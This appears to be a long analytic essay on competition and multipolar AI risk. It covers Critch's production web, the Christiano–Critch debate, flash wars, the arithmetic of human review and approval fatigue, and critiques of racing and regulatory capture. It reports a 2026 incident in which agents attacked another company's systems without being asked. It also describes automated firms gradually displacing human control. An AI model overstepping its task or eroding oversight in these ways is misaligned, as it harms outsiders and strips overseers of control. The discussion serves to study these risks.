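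Using more varied models would make simultaneous failure less likely, but it could increase miscoordination, as the driving test suggests. Similarity can also help agents cooperate. Some decision theorists argue that an agent facing a close copy of itself should expect the copy to make the same choice, and so should cooperate rather than try to exploit it. Similarity would also make it easier for agents to collude.

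### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch, a former algorithmic stock trader, applied the argument to a whole economy rather than to particular groups of agents. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he asks readers to look for processes that continue no matter who takes part in them.

His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, so the process is robust. It is also "agent-agnostic", because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. Persuading one walker to go somewhere else can be harder than persuading the whole group.

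Critch's main story is about companies that gradually form what he calls a production web:

1. Competing technology companies sell "management assistants", programs that analyse a firm's cash flow, work and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can run their staff directly.
2. Firms that keep people in charge fall behind. Companies in almost every industry automate their management, sometimes including the chief executive.
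3. The most automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities trade increasingly with each other and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they no longer need anything from companies outside the web.
4. One firm develops a version of the software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management assistants. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
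5. Banks run by people are too slow for these firms, so the firms switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail that would have told them what was going on.
6. Goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are harming anyone. Even their directors can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them.
7. People eventually realise that the companies' aims conflict with human survival. By then the facilities are well defended and people depend on them. The companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

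At first, these companies need people as workers, suppliers and bankers, and they have to satisfy regulators who can shut them down. Each of these dependencies disappears for an ordinary business reason. The companies keep supplying people with goods for a long time, so the change looks like prosperity until late in the story.

No single company can prevent this by stopping, because its competitors would take its business. Critch calls competitive pressure a control loop, meaning it keeps pushing the economy towards faster production even when individual firms behave differently.

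He makes this point by varying the story, which ends the same way in every version. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose influence.

Critch gives war as another example. Two countries each use AI to watch for an attack, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. One country's system malfunctions and reports an attack. The mutual threats turn this false alarm into a catastrophe whether software launches the retaliation or officers do so under standing orders.

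Critch wants each AI system to have strong preferences against harming people, but this view suggests that making each system safe is not enough. He therefore also wants to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and design more cooperative ways for firms to interact. He adds that some agent-agnostic processes are good. For example, he favours a proposed market in which private bodies compete to offer better ways of regulating AI.

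The story assumes that firms always adopt the most efficient arrangement available and that inefficient firms soon lose. A reviewer of the post pointed out that large organisations can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may object to automation. These obstacles would slow the process and might give governments time to act.

### Would an aligned company do this?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection in the comments on Critch's post. He asked why any of these companies would try to maximise production if its AI were really aligned with its shareholders, who want production because they hope to benefit from the proceeds. An aligned company might well automate everything and compete as hard as any other, but it would still hand over the proceeds when its owners asked.

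Christiano searched the story for the decision that would turn such a company against its owners. An aligned chief executive could explain the danger to the board, since the outcome would be as bad for the company's purposes as for the directors. If oxygen were running out, an aligned system would work as hard to secure it as it did to secure electricity for its factories. He concluded that the companies in the story were misaligned in the ordinary sense. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, made a similar objection.

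Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and he described how a board might give some of it up. At first, the directors of an automated company meet regularly with its AI chief executive to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act with fewer of them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the directors' wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead because competitors are doing the same.

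In Critch's account of the production web, every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law. Each part of the web stays aligned enough with the people who deal with it that they let it continue, but the web as a whole still displaces human control.

Christiano didn't accept this as an example of aligned AI. He said alignment research is meant to prevent exactly this kind of system, which keeps its owner satisfied with each decision while moving further from what the owner really wants. The dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. Christiano counts the system as misaligned because it ends up far from what its owner wants, while Critch emphasises that the directors knowingly loosened their control and had a competitive reason to.

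### How much does it cost to keep people in charge?

The two men's more substantial disagreement was over how large a disadvantage a company or country accepts by looking after people. Christiano thought it would be tiny. Suppose most of the economy reinvests 99% of its income and one group reinvests only 95%, spending the rest on human needs. He estimated that the economy would have to grow 10,000-fold before that group's share of the world fell by about half.

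Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run but thought that small advantages could matter early on. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group inside one of them cares mainly about efficiency, and its methods make that culture slightly more productive. The change is so gradual that no one becomes alarmed enough to negotiate a limit. Eventually the other culture feels threatened and copies the methods.

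Critch also argued that automated firms could agree more easily on simple aims, such as producing more, than on complicated ones, such as protecting human values. Christiano asked for an example. He couldn't see why manufacturers in the United States and China would cooperate better than the two countries could, since a firm that gave its knowledge to foreign competitors would usually lose. Critch answered that fast automated negotiators could agree on lower prices for each other whenever both companies gained.

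Carl Shulman, a co-author of the original race model, doubted that governments would let matters go so far. He argued that AI advisers that were even reasonably aligned would warn national leaders that they and everyone else were about to die. He thought a handful of powers could force a slowdown and would have every reason to agree on one. Critch was less confident. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10% chance that humans would go extinct this century because two or more cultures progressively gave up control of their technology, compared with at most about 3% for extinction through a takeover by a single system.

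Another participant suggested that a war could result from AI advisers that are aligned with their owners' wishes but less competent than leaders believe. In this scenario, leaders see that AI performs well in other fields and assume that it is equally good at military strategy. They adopt automatic retaliation on its advice, and a crisis then moves too fast for anyone to reverse the decision. Shulman thought leaders were unlikely to hand over so much power to systems that were so bad at forecasting the result.

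Critch agreed with another reader that the production web requires failures of both alignment and coordination, and that solving either problem would make it implausible. The remaining dispute is about which problem is easier to solve. Christiano expected more from work on making each system do what its owner wants. Critch thought companies already had strong reasons to do that work, so an additional researcher could achieve more by studying how AI systems and the institutions using them might cooperate.

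One reader suggested that the answer depends on how difficult the board's regular checks would be. If a small team could do them in a few days, competition might lead the company to drop them while the AI was still only slightly misaligned, as Critch imagines. If they took a large part of the effort needed to train the system, Christiano's description would fit better, because the company would have started with an AI that its owners could barely control.

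## The view that speed takes decisions out of human hands

The directors in Critch's story gave up their meetings because the meetings slowed the company down. The argument about speed is that the same reasoning applies wherever a person has to approve what a machine does, so competitors will remove these approvals one after another, even if they would all rather keep people in charge.

### Why one side's delegation puts pressure on the other

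A human approval takes roughly the same time however fast the opponent is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an officer needs 60 seconds to approve a move. If the enemy moves every ten minutes, the wait hardly matters. If it moves every five seconds, it gets in twelve moves while the officer is deciding. The number of enemy moves per approval is

h / T,

where h is the approval time and T is the interval between the enemy's moves. Training and better screens might reduce h a little, but automation can reduce T enormously.

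The officer's side can regain those moves by dropping the approval. It then moves every five seconds too, which puts the enemy at a greater disadvantage if it still requires any approvals. Each side therefore has a reason to drop approval for the kinds of action where seconds matter most, and later for others. Paul Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that countries have already had air and missile defences with automatic modes since at least the 1980s, because some attacks leave people no time to respond. He expects this narrow area of machine control to grow over several decades.

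The pressure to hand decisions to machines exists even if they make worse decisions than people. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors switched to "Terminators" that decided faster but badly. Suppose a person takes a minute to choose and is right 95% of the time, while a machine takes five seconds and is right 70% of the time. In that minute, the machine makes 12 choices and on average gets 8.4 right and 3.6 wrong. The machine's side probably wins if each mistake wastes a cheap drone, but using the machine would be reckless if each mistake could start a war.

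*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) describes this competition as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. Scharre rejects the label "arms race" in its usual sense, which requires abnormally fast growth in military spending. By one estimate, AI research took up only about 0.7% of the US defence budget in 2020. But he thinks states could have an arms race in speed, in which everyone automates more, nobody gains a lasting advantage and people lose control over the violence. Some Chinese scholars call the point at which combat outpaces human decisions a battlefield "singularity".

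### Flash war

Scharre worries that this could lead to a "flash war", in which automated forces escalate a conflict without anyone ordering it. The name comes from flash crashes in financial markets. Exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast, but battlefields have no equivalent, as he noted in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018).

Suppose two countries let software answer any attack within ten seconds, with 1.2 times the force of the attack. One system mistakes a glitch for an attack and fires back. Its response is real, so the other system answers it. Each pair of responses multiplies the force by 1.2 × 1.2, or 1.44, just as the two booksellers' programs multiplied their prices. After ten such rounds, which take at most 200 seconds, the force is about 38 times what it was at the start.

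If officers applied the same rule but took five minutes over each response, ten rounds would last 100 minutes. The force used would escalate to the same level, but the two governments would have time to telephone each other. If each side answered with 0.8 times the force it had just faced, the exchange would die out at either speed. A flash war therefore requires both a rule that escalates and a pace too fast for anyone to suspend it.

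*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues, makes a similar argument about automatic retaliation. If several countries adopt it, an accident or false alarm could become a full-scale war before people intervene. The paper cites MonsterMind, a US cyber defence programme that might in future launch counterattacks with no human involvement, as a sign that there is already some willingness to automate retaliation. It also describes a feedback loop in which AI speeds up war and faster war makes AI more necessary, because commanders can't keep up without it.

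Slower decisions help only if the people making them can depart from the rules they've been given. Critch's example of mutual threats ends in catastrophe even with officers in charge, because they follow standing orders. Scharre has more faith in human judgement, since a commander can tell soldiers to defend themselves but not start a war, and they'll have some idea what that means. He is less sure that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way.

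An off switch may not be enough either, because operators have to work out what has gone wrong. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) illustrates this with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Several failures and automatic safety responses took place within the first 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed when it should have been open, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. They made some mistakes in the meantime, though they were acting on the best information they had.

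### When speed weakens deterrence, and when it doesn't

The political scientist Michael Horowitz has studied how faster war would affect nuclear deterrence. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of an earlier talk, distinguishes two features of autonomous weapons that often, but not necessarily, go together: they may act faster, and they may leave people with less control.

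Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how speed could be dangerous even if no machine controls a nuclear weapon. A government might fear losing a conventional war so quickly that it would have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It could respond by adopting launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land, or pre-delegation, which means authorizing lower-ranking commanders in advance to fire. People still make the decision under both policies, but launch on warning forces them to make it in a hurry, and pre-delegation leaves it to commanders instead of national leaders.

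There are good reasons to doubt that speed will take decisions out of human hands. Militaries want weapons that work, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. AI could also give leaders more time. Suppose a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive, officers need ten minutes to detect and confirm it, and carrying out an order takes five. The leader then has ten minutes to decide. If software halves the time for detection and confirmation, the leader has 15. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) had already argued in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that well-used automation could provide more time in a crisis, but that the need to fight at machine speed could cause unintended escalation.

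Horowitz argues that much depends on a state's confidence in its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country whose submarines would survive can wait to find out whether an alarm is real. Requiring human approval adds very little risk, so the argument for delegation doesn't apply to it. Waiting is too dangerous for a country that expects to lose its weapons in the first strike, so Horowitz suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might find automation more tempting. Rendall and colleagues likewise think that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, though they grant that delegation could make the decisions more rational.

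Horowitz says there isn't enough evidence yet to settle the question. He expects the greatest danger early on, when people may trust a new system more than its performance justifies. Later they may trust it too little and ignore it when it correctly identifies a false alarm.

### The arithmetic of supervision

Ordinary businesses face a less dramatic version of the problem, because their agents can do more than their staff can check. Suppose a company has 100 agents and each acts every ten seconds. Together they take 36,000 actions an hour. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds for each action can clear 120 an hour, so the company needs 300 reviewers, or three for every agent. In general,

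reviewers needed = agents × review time / time between actions.

If the agents become ten times as fast, the company needs 3,000 reviewers. Few companies would hire that many, since they adopted agents to save labour.

The company could hire ten people to check a random sample of 1,200 actions an hour, or one in 30. If one action in 10,000 does serious harm, the agents take 3.6 harmful actions an hour, and the reviewers miss 29 out of every 30 of them. Sampling is a decent way to estimate how often agents go wrong, but it stops very few individual mistakes.

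Having people review only the actions that monitoring software flags works better. If the software flagged 90% of harmful actions and mistakenly flagged 3% of harmless ones, it would produce about 1,083 alerts an hour, which ten people could just about handle. Only about three of those alerts would be real, so each reviewer would see a real one about every three hours. A reviewer who approved every flagged action without looking would be right 99.7% of the time.

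Under these conditions, approval can easily become a habit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this "approval fatigue" to decades of research on automation. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and more so when they see it before forming their own view. They also lose skills they no longer practise. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that a better machine leaves its operator less prepared to take over when it fails.

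Careless approval could also make the agents worse. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers may treat approvals as a sign of success and use them in training. If tired reviewers approve plans for sounding confident, training would favour agents that write plans that sound confident.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity told a US government consultation that approval fatigue was a core vulnerability. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause this fatigue deliberately.

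### Which decisions need a person?

The calculation above treats all 36,000 actions alike, but most of what an agent does is trivial, such as opening a file. Microsoft argued in the same consultation that people should review only high-impact or uncertain actions. If one action in 300 meets that description, a single reviewer can check them all. An agent can also finish a piece of work and present all the changes together, so that the reviewer judges them as a whole.

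This is probably the best reply to the arithmetic, but it works only if someone sorts the actions correctly. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend human review for several kinds of action, including those that are irreversible, are novel or affect outsiders. They also warn that when several agents share a task, no single log contains all the reasoning behind a decision. A harmful result could therefore come from steps that each look too minor to send to a reviewer.

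Many important decisions aren't urgent, even in war. Scharre notes that AI won't make missiles or aircraft fly much faster. A missile exchange might take several hours, and a ground invasion would take days at least. He also thinks militaries will adopt the technology slowly, so something like a battlefield singularity may be 30 or 40 years away. He makes an exception for cyberspace, where attacks can already disable infrastructure in seconds and he expects people to give up control much sooner. A slow war could still begin with a fast cyber exchange. Horowitz notes that some states mix their nuclear and conventional command systems, so a cyberattack meant for one might reach the other and look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

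Where people can't approve each action, they can set limits beforehand. A company might cap what an agent can spend, and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania has proposed circuit breakers for military AI. In the retaliation example, a rule that halted both systems after the second round would have prevented the war. But a limit can start a war if crossing it triggers an attack. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which armies program their red lines into drones. One violation triggers a response that crosses a more serious line, and so on, while leaders hesitate to back down because they would look weak. A limit is safer if reaching it makes the system stop and wait for a person.

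AI can also help people supervise AI, for example by searching logs or summarising what a group of agents did. Scharre suggests asking a system to argue that an apparent nuclear attack is a false alarm. Officers would get a list of things to check and would still make the decision themselves. Letting one AI system approve another's work is riskier. Reid and colleagues warn that the two may make the same mistakes, like the ten banks that shared a model.

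### Competing on the limits

People who worry about speed answer that rivals will also compete by loosening these safeguards. For example, two firms might use AI agents to pay suppliers, with a person approving any payment above $1,000. One firm raises the threshold to $5,000, pays faster and gets better terms, so the other does the same. Both still have a person approving the larger payments, but either could raise the threshold again next year.

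Good supervision can itself tempt managers to cut back on human approval. Reid and colleagues want organisations to set a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the queue grows too long, the organisation should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. They also recommend planting known errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention. These measures take time or money, and a manager under pressure could shorten the queue without spending either by deciding that fewer actions need approval.

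Competition doesn't lead states and companies to drop every limit, however. Scharre argues that the United States should keep people in control of nuclear launches whatever other countries do, since automating them would be unwise even if a rival did it first. A firm might likewise keep a check that prevents it from bankrupting itself. Competitors are most likely to drop a limit when the delay it causes would hurt them but much of the harm from a mistake would fall on others.

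## The view that the danger is overstated or that rivalry improves safety

Some critics of the case against competition doubt that states are racing at all. Others expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to keep control of it, or think competition makes products safer. Still others suspect that the warnings mainly help the companies that are already ahead. Commentators often combine these arguments, but the first three dispute different steps in the reasoning from competition to harm, and the suspicion about motives doesn't refute any of those steps.

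### Is there an arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre rejects the term "arms race" using a test from Michael Wallace, who studied arms races in the 1970s. Wallace reserved the term for rivals whose military spending grew by more than 10% a year after inflation, and sometimes by as much as 25%, compared with a normal rate of 4% to 5%. Scharre found no such growth in AI, with AI research making up less than 1% of the US defence budget.

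Scharre also objects to the word "arms". AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and most private investment in it has nothing to do with weapons. He expects civilian uses to matter more to national power in the long run, as they did during the industrial revolution. Between 1830 and 1890, output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose by only 7% in Russia. A country can't win this kind of competition by fielding an untested weapon a few months early.

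However, the spending test is a poor guide to how hurried militaries are. If the Pentagon had doubled its spending on AI research in one year, its total budget would have grown by about 0.7%, far below Wallace's threshold. Two countries could therefore compete fiercely over military software without meeting the definition of an arms race. Scharre himself thinks a perceived race could lead militaries to skip testing, and he advises governments to stop talking about an "AI arms race" because the phrase may encourage other states to take shortcuts.

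Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) that the story of a race for dominance between the United States and China was a fiction at the start and in important ways still is. A race requires both sides to be trying to win, and he finds the stronger versions of the story almost entirely in the West. Many of the people who promote it stand to gain from investments or looser rules. For example, *Against racing to AGI* notes that OpenAI has opposed rules on its use of copyrighted material by saying they would hurt the United States in the race against China.

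If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, China's behaviour shouldn't look like a sprint to AGI, and so far it mostly doesn't. Chan told Congress much the same. But Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* partly attributes Chinese developers' different priorities to constraints on their industry. Developers that hold back because they lack chips might start sprinting once they can buy enough.

One country can also race while its rival does not. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites an account of private conversations in which senior officials under President Biden said they calculated every move to keep China from winning the AI race. Rendall and colleagues add that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that the experts in a Cambridge essay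 collection likewise fear that talk of a race could become self-fulfilling.

Even if this argument is entirely correct, it rules out rivalry as a cause of haste only for governments. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself says that a race to AGI exists, mostly among companies based in the United States. He also warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) that both the rhetoric of a race and an actual race could encourage people to cut corners on safety.

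### Will AI spread slowly enough?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. Their argument would apply to companies as well. They separate inventing new methods, such as large language models, from developing products that use them and from people adopting those products. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with programming: the language model came first, then code editors built on it, and then individuals making simple apps for themselves. He stresses that there is a big gap between a model and a product, and that testing the model doesn't show whether the product is useful.

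Slow adoption matters for the race models because the teams in them cut safety to win a large prize with a small lead. If customers need ten years to reorganise their work around a new kind of AI, a developer that arrives six months late loses little. Regulators and courts would also have time to learn from small failures before large ones became possible.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in charge of AI, and predict that controlling it will make up a growing part of people's jobs. They oppose drastic measures based on the fear of superintelligence, because these could make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They prefer to make society resilient, so that it can absorb shocks it didn't foresee. They present these predictions as the median outcome and don't attach probabilities to them.

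When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, some people took that as support for the thesis that AI is a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor rejected this support for their thesis, questioning how reliable anyone's evidence could be if one product update changed their view of AI's future. By the same reasoning, one impressive model wouldn't refute the thesis either.

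The faster progress of 2026 is a harder test of the view that the danger is overstated. In September, Narayanan responded to a chart from Anthropic showing how much of its own work it had automated. He pointed to software engineering, where AI was already writing nearly all the code for many teams. Those teams were releasing software moderately faster, but they still needed engineers, and it was unclear how much users had benefited. He expects other intellectual jobs to change in a similar way, with AI doing whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the essential but hard-to-define work in between.

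Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on that remaining work. If AI does a share f of a job almost instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole job becomes

1 / (1 − f)

times as fast. Handing over half the work doubles the pace, and handing over 80% makes it five times as fast. But at 95% the figure is 20, and at 100% there is no human bottleneck left. Narayanan's prediction therefore requires the human share to stop shrinking at some point well above zero.

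According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has since found that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR estimated that 80% of this acceleration came from AI help with writing code, though with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned METR's report and removed the most useful evidence from the public version.

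A doubling fits Narayanan's account quite well, since one would expect it if AI did about half the work. It fits his opponents' account too, if AI's share of the work is still rising. Benchmark scores also don't measure how fast hospitals or banks adopt the models, and he and Kapoor expect most of the delay to come from adoption.

However, slow adoption can't protect anyone from systems that do damage before customers use them. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, which were unrelated to their task. The economic damage was minimal, but a developer running its own agents was enough to cause the incident, without any lengthy reorganisation of the economy.

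Narayanan makes an exception for part of this danger. He thinks human control could break down under "full RSI", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors in a closed loop without people. He would rather regulate that loop than limit computing power. OpenAI has said that fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely.

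The normal-technology argument is strongest against the claim that speed removes decisions from human control. It also weakens the claim about haste, because a short lead is worth less when the market adopts AI slowly. It does little to answer the concern about interaction failures, which ordinary technology can also cause. The booksellers' pricing programs were ordinary technology, and their interaction drove the price of a textbook above $23 million.

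### When safety sells

Anthropic has long argued that competition can improve safety. Amodei describes the company's aim as a "race to the top", in which a developer shows that it can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies compete on safety. If this works, careful developers should gain customers, and their rivals should copy them to win those customers back.

Tsoy's model of travel agencies and their chatbots, described earlier, shows how this can happen when mistakes cost the buyer money. Other kinds of harm may give a developer much less reason to care. Suppose a safeguard costs c per customer and lowers the chance of a serious failure by d. The failure would cost the customer B and outsiders T. The safeguard pays for itself if

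d × (v × B + k × T) > c.

Here v is the share of the customer's risk that the customer can see and would pay to avoid, and k is the share of outsiders' losses that the developer has to bear.

Take a safeguard that costs $2 and prevents a $5,000 loss in one case out of a thousand, so it saves $5 on average. These numbers are invented, but they show how the result depends on who is hurt:

| Who suffers the loss | What the developer gains | Worth adding? |
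|---|---|---|
| The customer, who can see the whole risk | $5.00 | Yes |
| The customer, who can see a fifth of it | $1.00 | No |
| Outsiders, with the developer paying a tenth of their losses | $0.50 | No |
| Outsiders, with the developer paying half of their losses | $2.50 | Yes |

The safeguard is worth more than it costs in every row. Courts can close the gap by making developers pay for harm to outsiders, but in this example developers would have to pay for more than 40% of the losses. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) cites former antitrust regulator Lina Khan's point that the US Federal Trade Commission could do far more to hold AI companies liable.

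Insurers could help by charging careful developers less, which would make the risk of a future lawsuit part of a developer's yearly costs. But premiums would cover only claims that courts were likely to uphold, and insurers have no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate the cost of a new one. Bankruptcy also limits how much a developer can lose. Amodei fears that a more capable group of agents could soon do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. A developer worth $10 billion that caused a $200 billion disaster could lose only a twentieth of the cost to others.

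Even a buyer who bears the harm directly may not insist on safety. Militaries want reliable weapons because their own troops suffer when equipment fails, but the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* recounts that schedule pressure led the programme to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than the tests.

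The Osprey case complicates both sides' arguments. The military had a strong interest in safety but didn't know how dangerous the aircraft was until it had tested it, which counts against the idea that such a buyer will ensure safety. But the manager blamed a budget deadline and didn't mention a foreign rival, so an organisation can rush even when it isn't racing a competitor.

Unlike the Osprey's crews, AI customers can easily leave. In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, Doctorow (2026) says OpenAI's best customers moved to Claude almost overnight after a major update. Makers of AI gadgets told him they could change suppliers with a click. A developer that became known for unreliable products could presumably lose its customers just as quickly. But the customers in Doctorow's example left for a newer model, and he doesn't suggest they thought it was safer. Easy switching rewards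 developers for whatever qualities buyers notice, and it makes a few months' delay more damaging to a developer than the normal-technology argument implies.

Competition of this sort could therefore discourage companies from rushing out products with faults that buyers can see. It helps less with interaction failures, because when several companies' systems cause harm together, customers may not know whose product to avoid. Amodei no longer thinks the race to the top is enough. He accepts that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and he now wants developers to slow the growth of capabilities and governments to require Anthropic's competitors to match some of its commitments.

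### Whom do the warnings help?

That proposal revived an old suspicion of regulatory capture, which happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, accepts Amodei's point about a race to the bottom and believes he is sincere. But he thinks all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. The company already does the testing and auditing it wants the government to require, so its rivals would have to make most of the changes. Karpf also notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

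Karpf objects mainly to letting the industry supervise itself. Amodei compares the outside evaluators he wants inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. He thinks evaluators without that backing would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

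Doctorow is more cynical. He thinks AI companies are trapped in ruinous competition because each has to keep building better models to hold on to its customers. They would love to stop, but agreeing not to compete would violate antitrust law, and Chinese open-weight models would take their customers anyway. In his view, a scare about superintelligence could lead the government to let the companies stop competing and to ban the Chinese models. He cites earlier cases in which large technology companies avoided competition, such as their secret agreement not to recruit each other's engineers. If openness weakens the incentive to race, as Gan's model suggests, a ban on open models might also strengthen that incentive.

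Some investors have similar worries about concentration. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reports that Joe Lonsdale, a venture investor and co-founder of Palantir, warned that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI favour could create an oligopoly. His warning is more credible because he has invested in Anthropic and would presumably profit if it were part of an oligopoly, though the rules might hurt his other technology investments.

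*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) argues that warnings about AI are not merely a strategy for leading companies to protect their lead, because most of the warnings come from elsewhere and the heads of AI companies gave the same ones before they had companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The survey is good evidence that companies didn't invent the fear of AI. It is much weaker evidence for any particular plan to slow down, since a researcher could share the fear and still agree with Karpf about who should be in charge.

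Employees made a similar request before Amodei's essay appeared. According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter in July asking the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary. Many of them probably own shares in their employers, so they aren't disinterested, but a letter from over a thousand people is hard to explain as a scheme by a few executives.

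The day after his attack on the moratorium, Doctorow conceded that some AI executives believe their warnings. In *On the sincerity of AI bosses* (Doctorow, 2026), he suggests that they work alongside cynics who find the warnings useful, and that each group thinks it is using the other.

Companies' motives matter much more for deciding who should write the rules than for deciding whether competition is dangerous. A company can benefit from a rule that is also necessary, just as a builder of fireproof houses benefits from a strict fire code. Doctorow's theory even depends on competition being too intense for the companies to escape on their own. He also denies that the models could become superintelligent, but that is a separate claim, and the capture argument provides no evidence for it.

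Several of these critics want more regulation. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls it foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. However, in an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bietti & Bellon on Technological Capture* (2026), the legal scholars Elettra Bietti and Anne Bellon argue that public agencies increasingly depend on AI companies for information and digital infrastructure, which gives the companies a new way to shape the law.

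The economist Tyler Cowen rejects the usual capture theory but isn't alarmed by the competition, which he sees as ordinary apart from its unusually high stakes. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (Cowen, 2026), he describes Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk as rivals who each sincerely believe that the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI. He advises people to watch spending on computing power, which was still rising despite talk of a pause.

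Cowen would like the leading companies to finish roughly level in a highly competitive market. The rivalry he describes is close to high enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where a close race between hostile teams that know each other's strength is about the most dangerous arrangement. But the model treats a safe victory by any one team as a good outcome for that team and leaves out what the winner would do with its power, which is the danger a tie would avoid.

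## Would one dominant actor be safer than many?

Cowen wants the leading companies to end up evenly matched so that none of them can dominate. Others want a single leader with rivals far behind or no rivals at all, because a leader that nobody can catch has less reason to hurry.

### An end to coordination failure

Nick Bostrom, a co-author of the original race model, gives the most general version of this idea in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005). He uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can stop any threat to its supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine would each be a singleton. Even a moral code could be one if nearly everyone followed it and enforced it on the rest.

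Any singleton could solve coordination problems that independent states and companies cannot. For example, it could order the companies in Critch's production web to slow down. Bostrom's examples include arms races and harmful evolutionary pressures, which a singleton could redirect by changing what gets rewarded.

### A lead as a safety margin

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had a less sweeping aim. He wanted the United States to have a wide lead over China in developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness*, describes a tight race as the most dangerous case because each side abandons caution for fear that the other will get there first. Rendall and colleagues quote his remedy, which is to "cash in" part of a healthy lead by doing extra alignment work.

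A country that is 12 months ahead could spend five months on safety and still be seven months ahead, but a country with a two-month lead would fall behind if it did the same. This fits the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a wider lead allows the leader to take more care.

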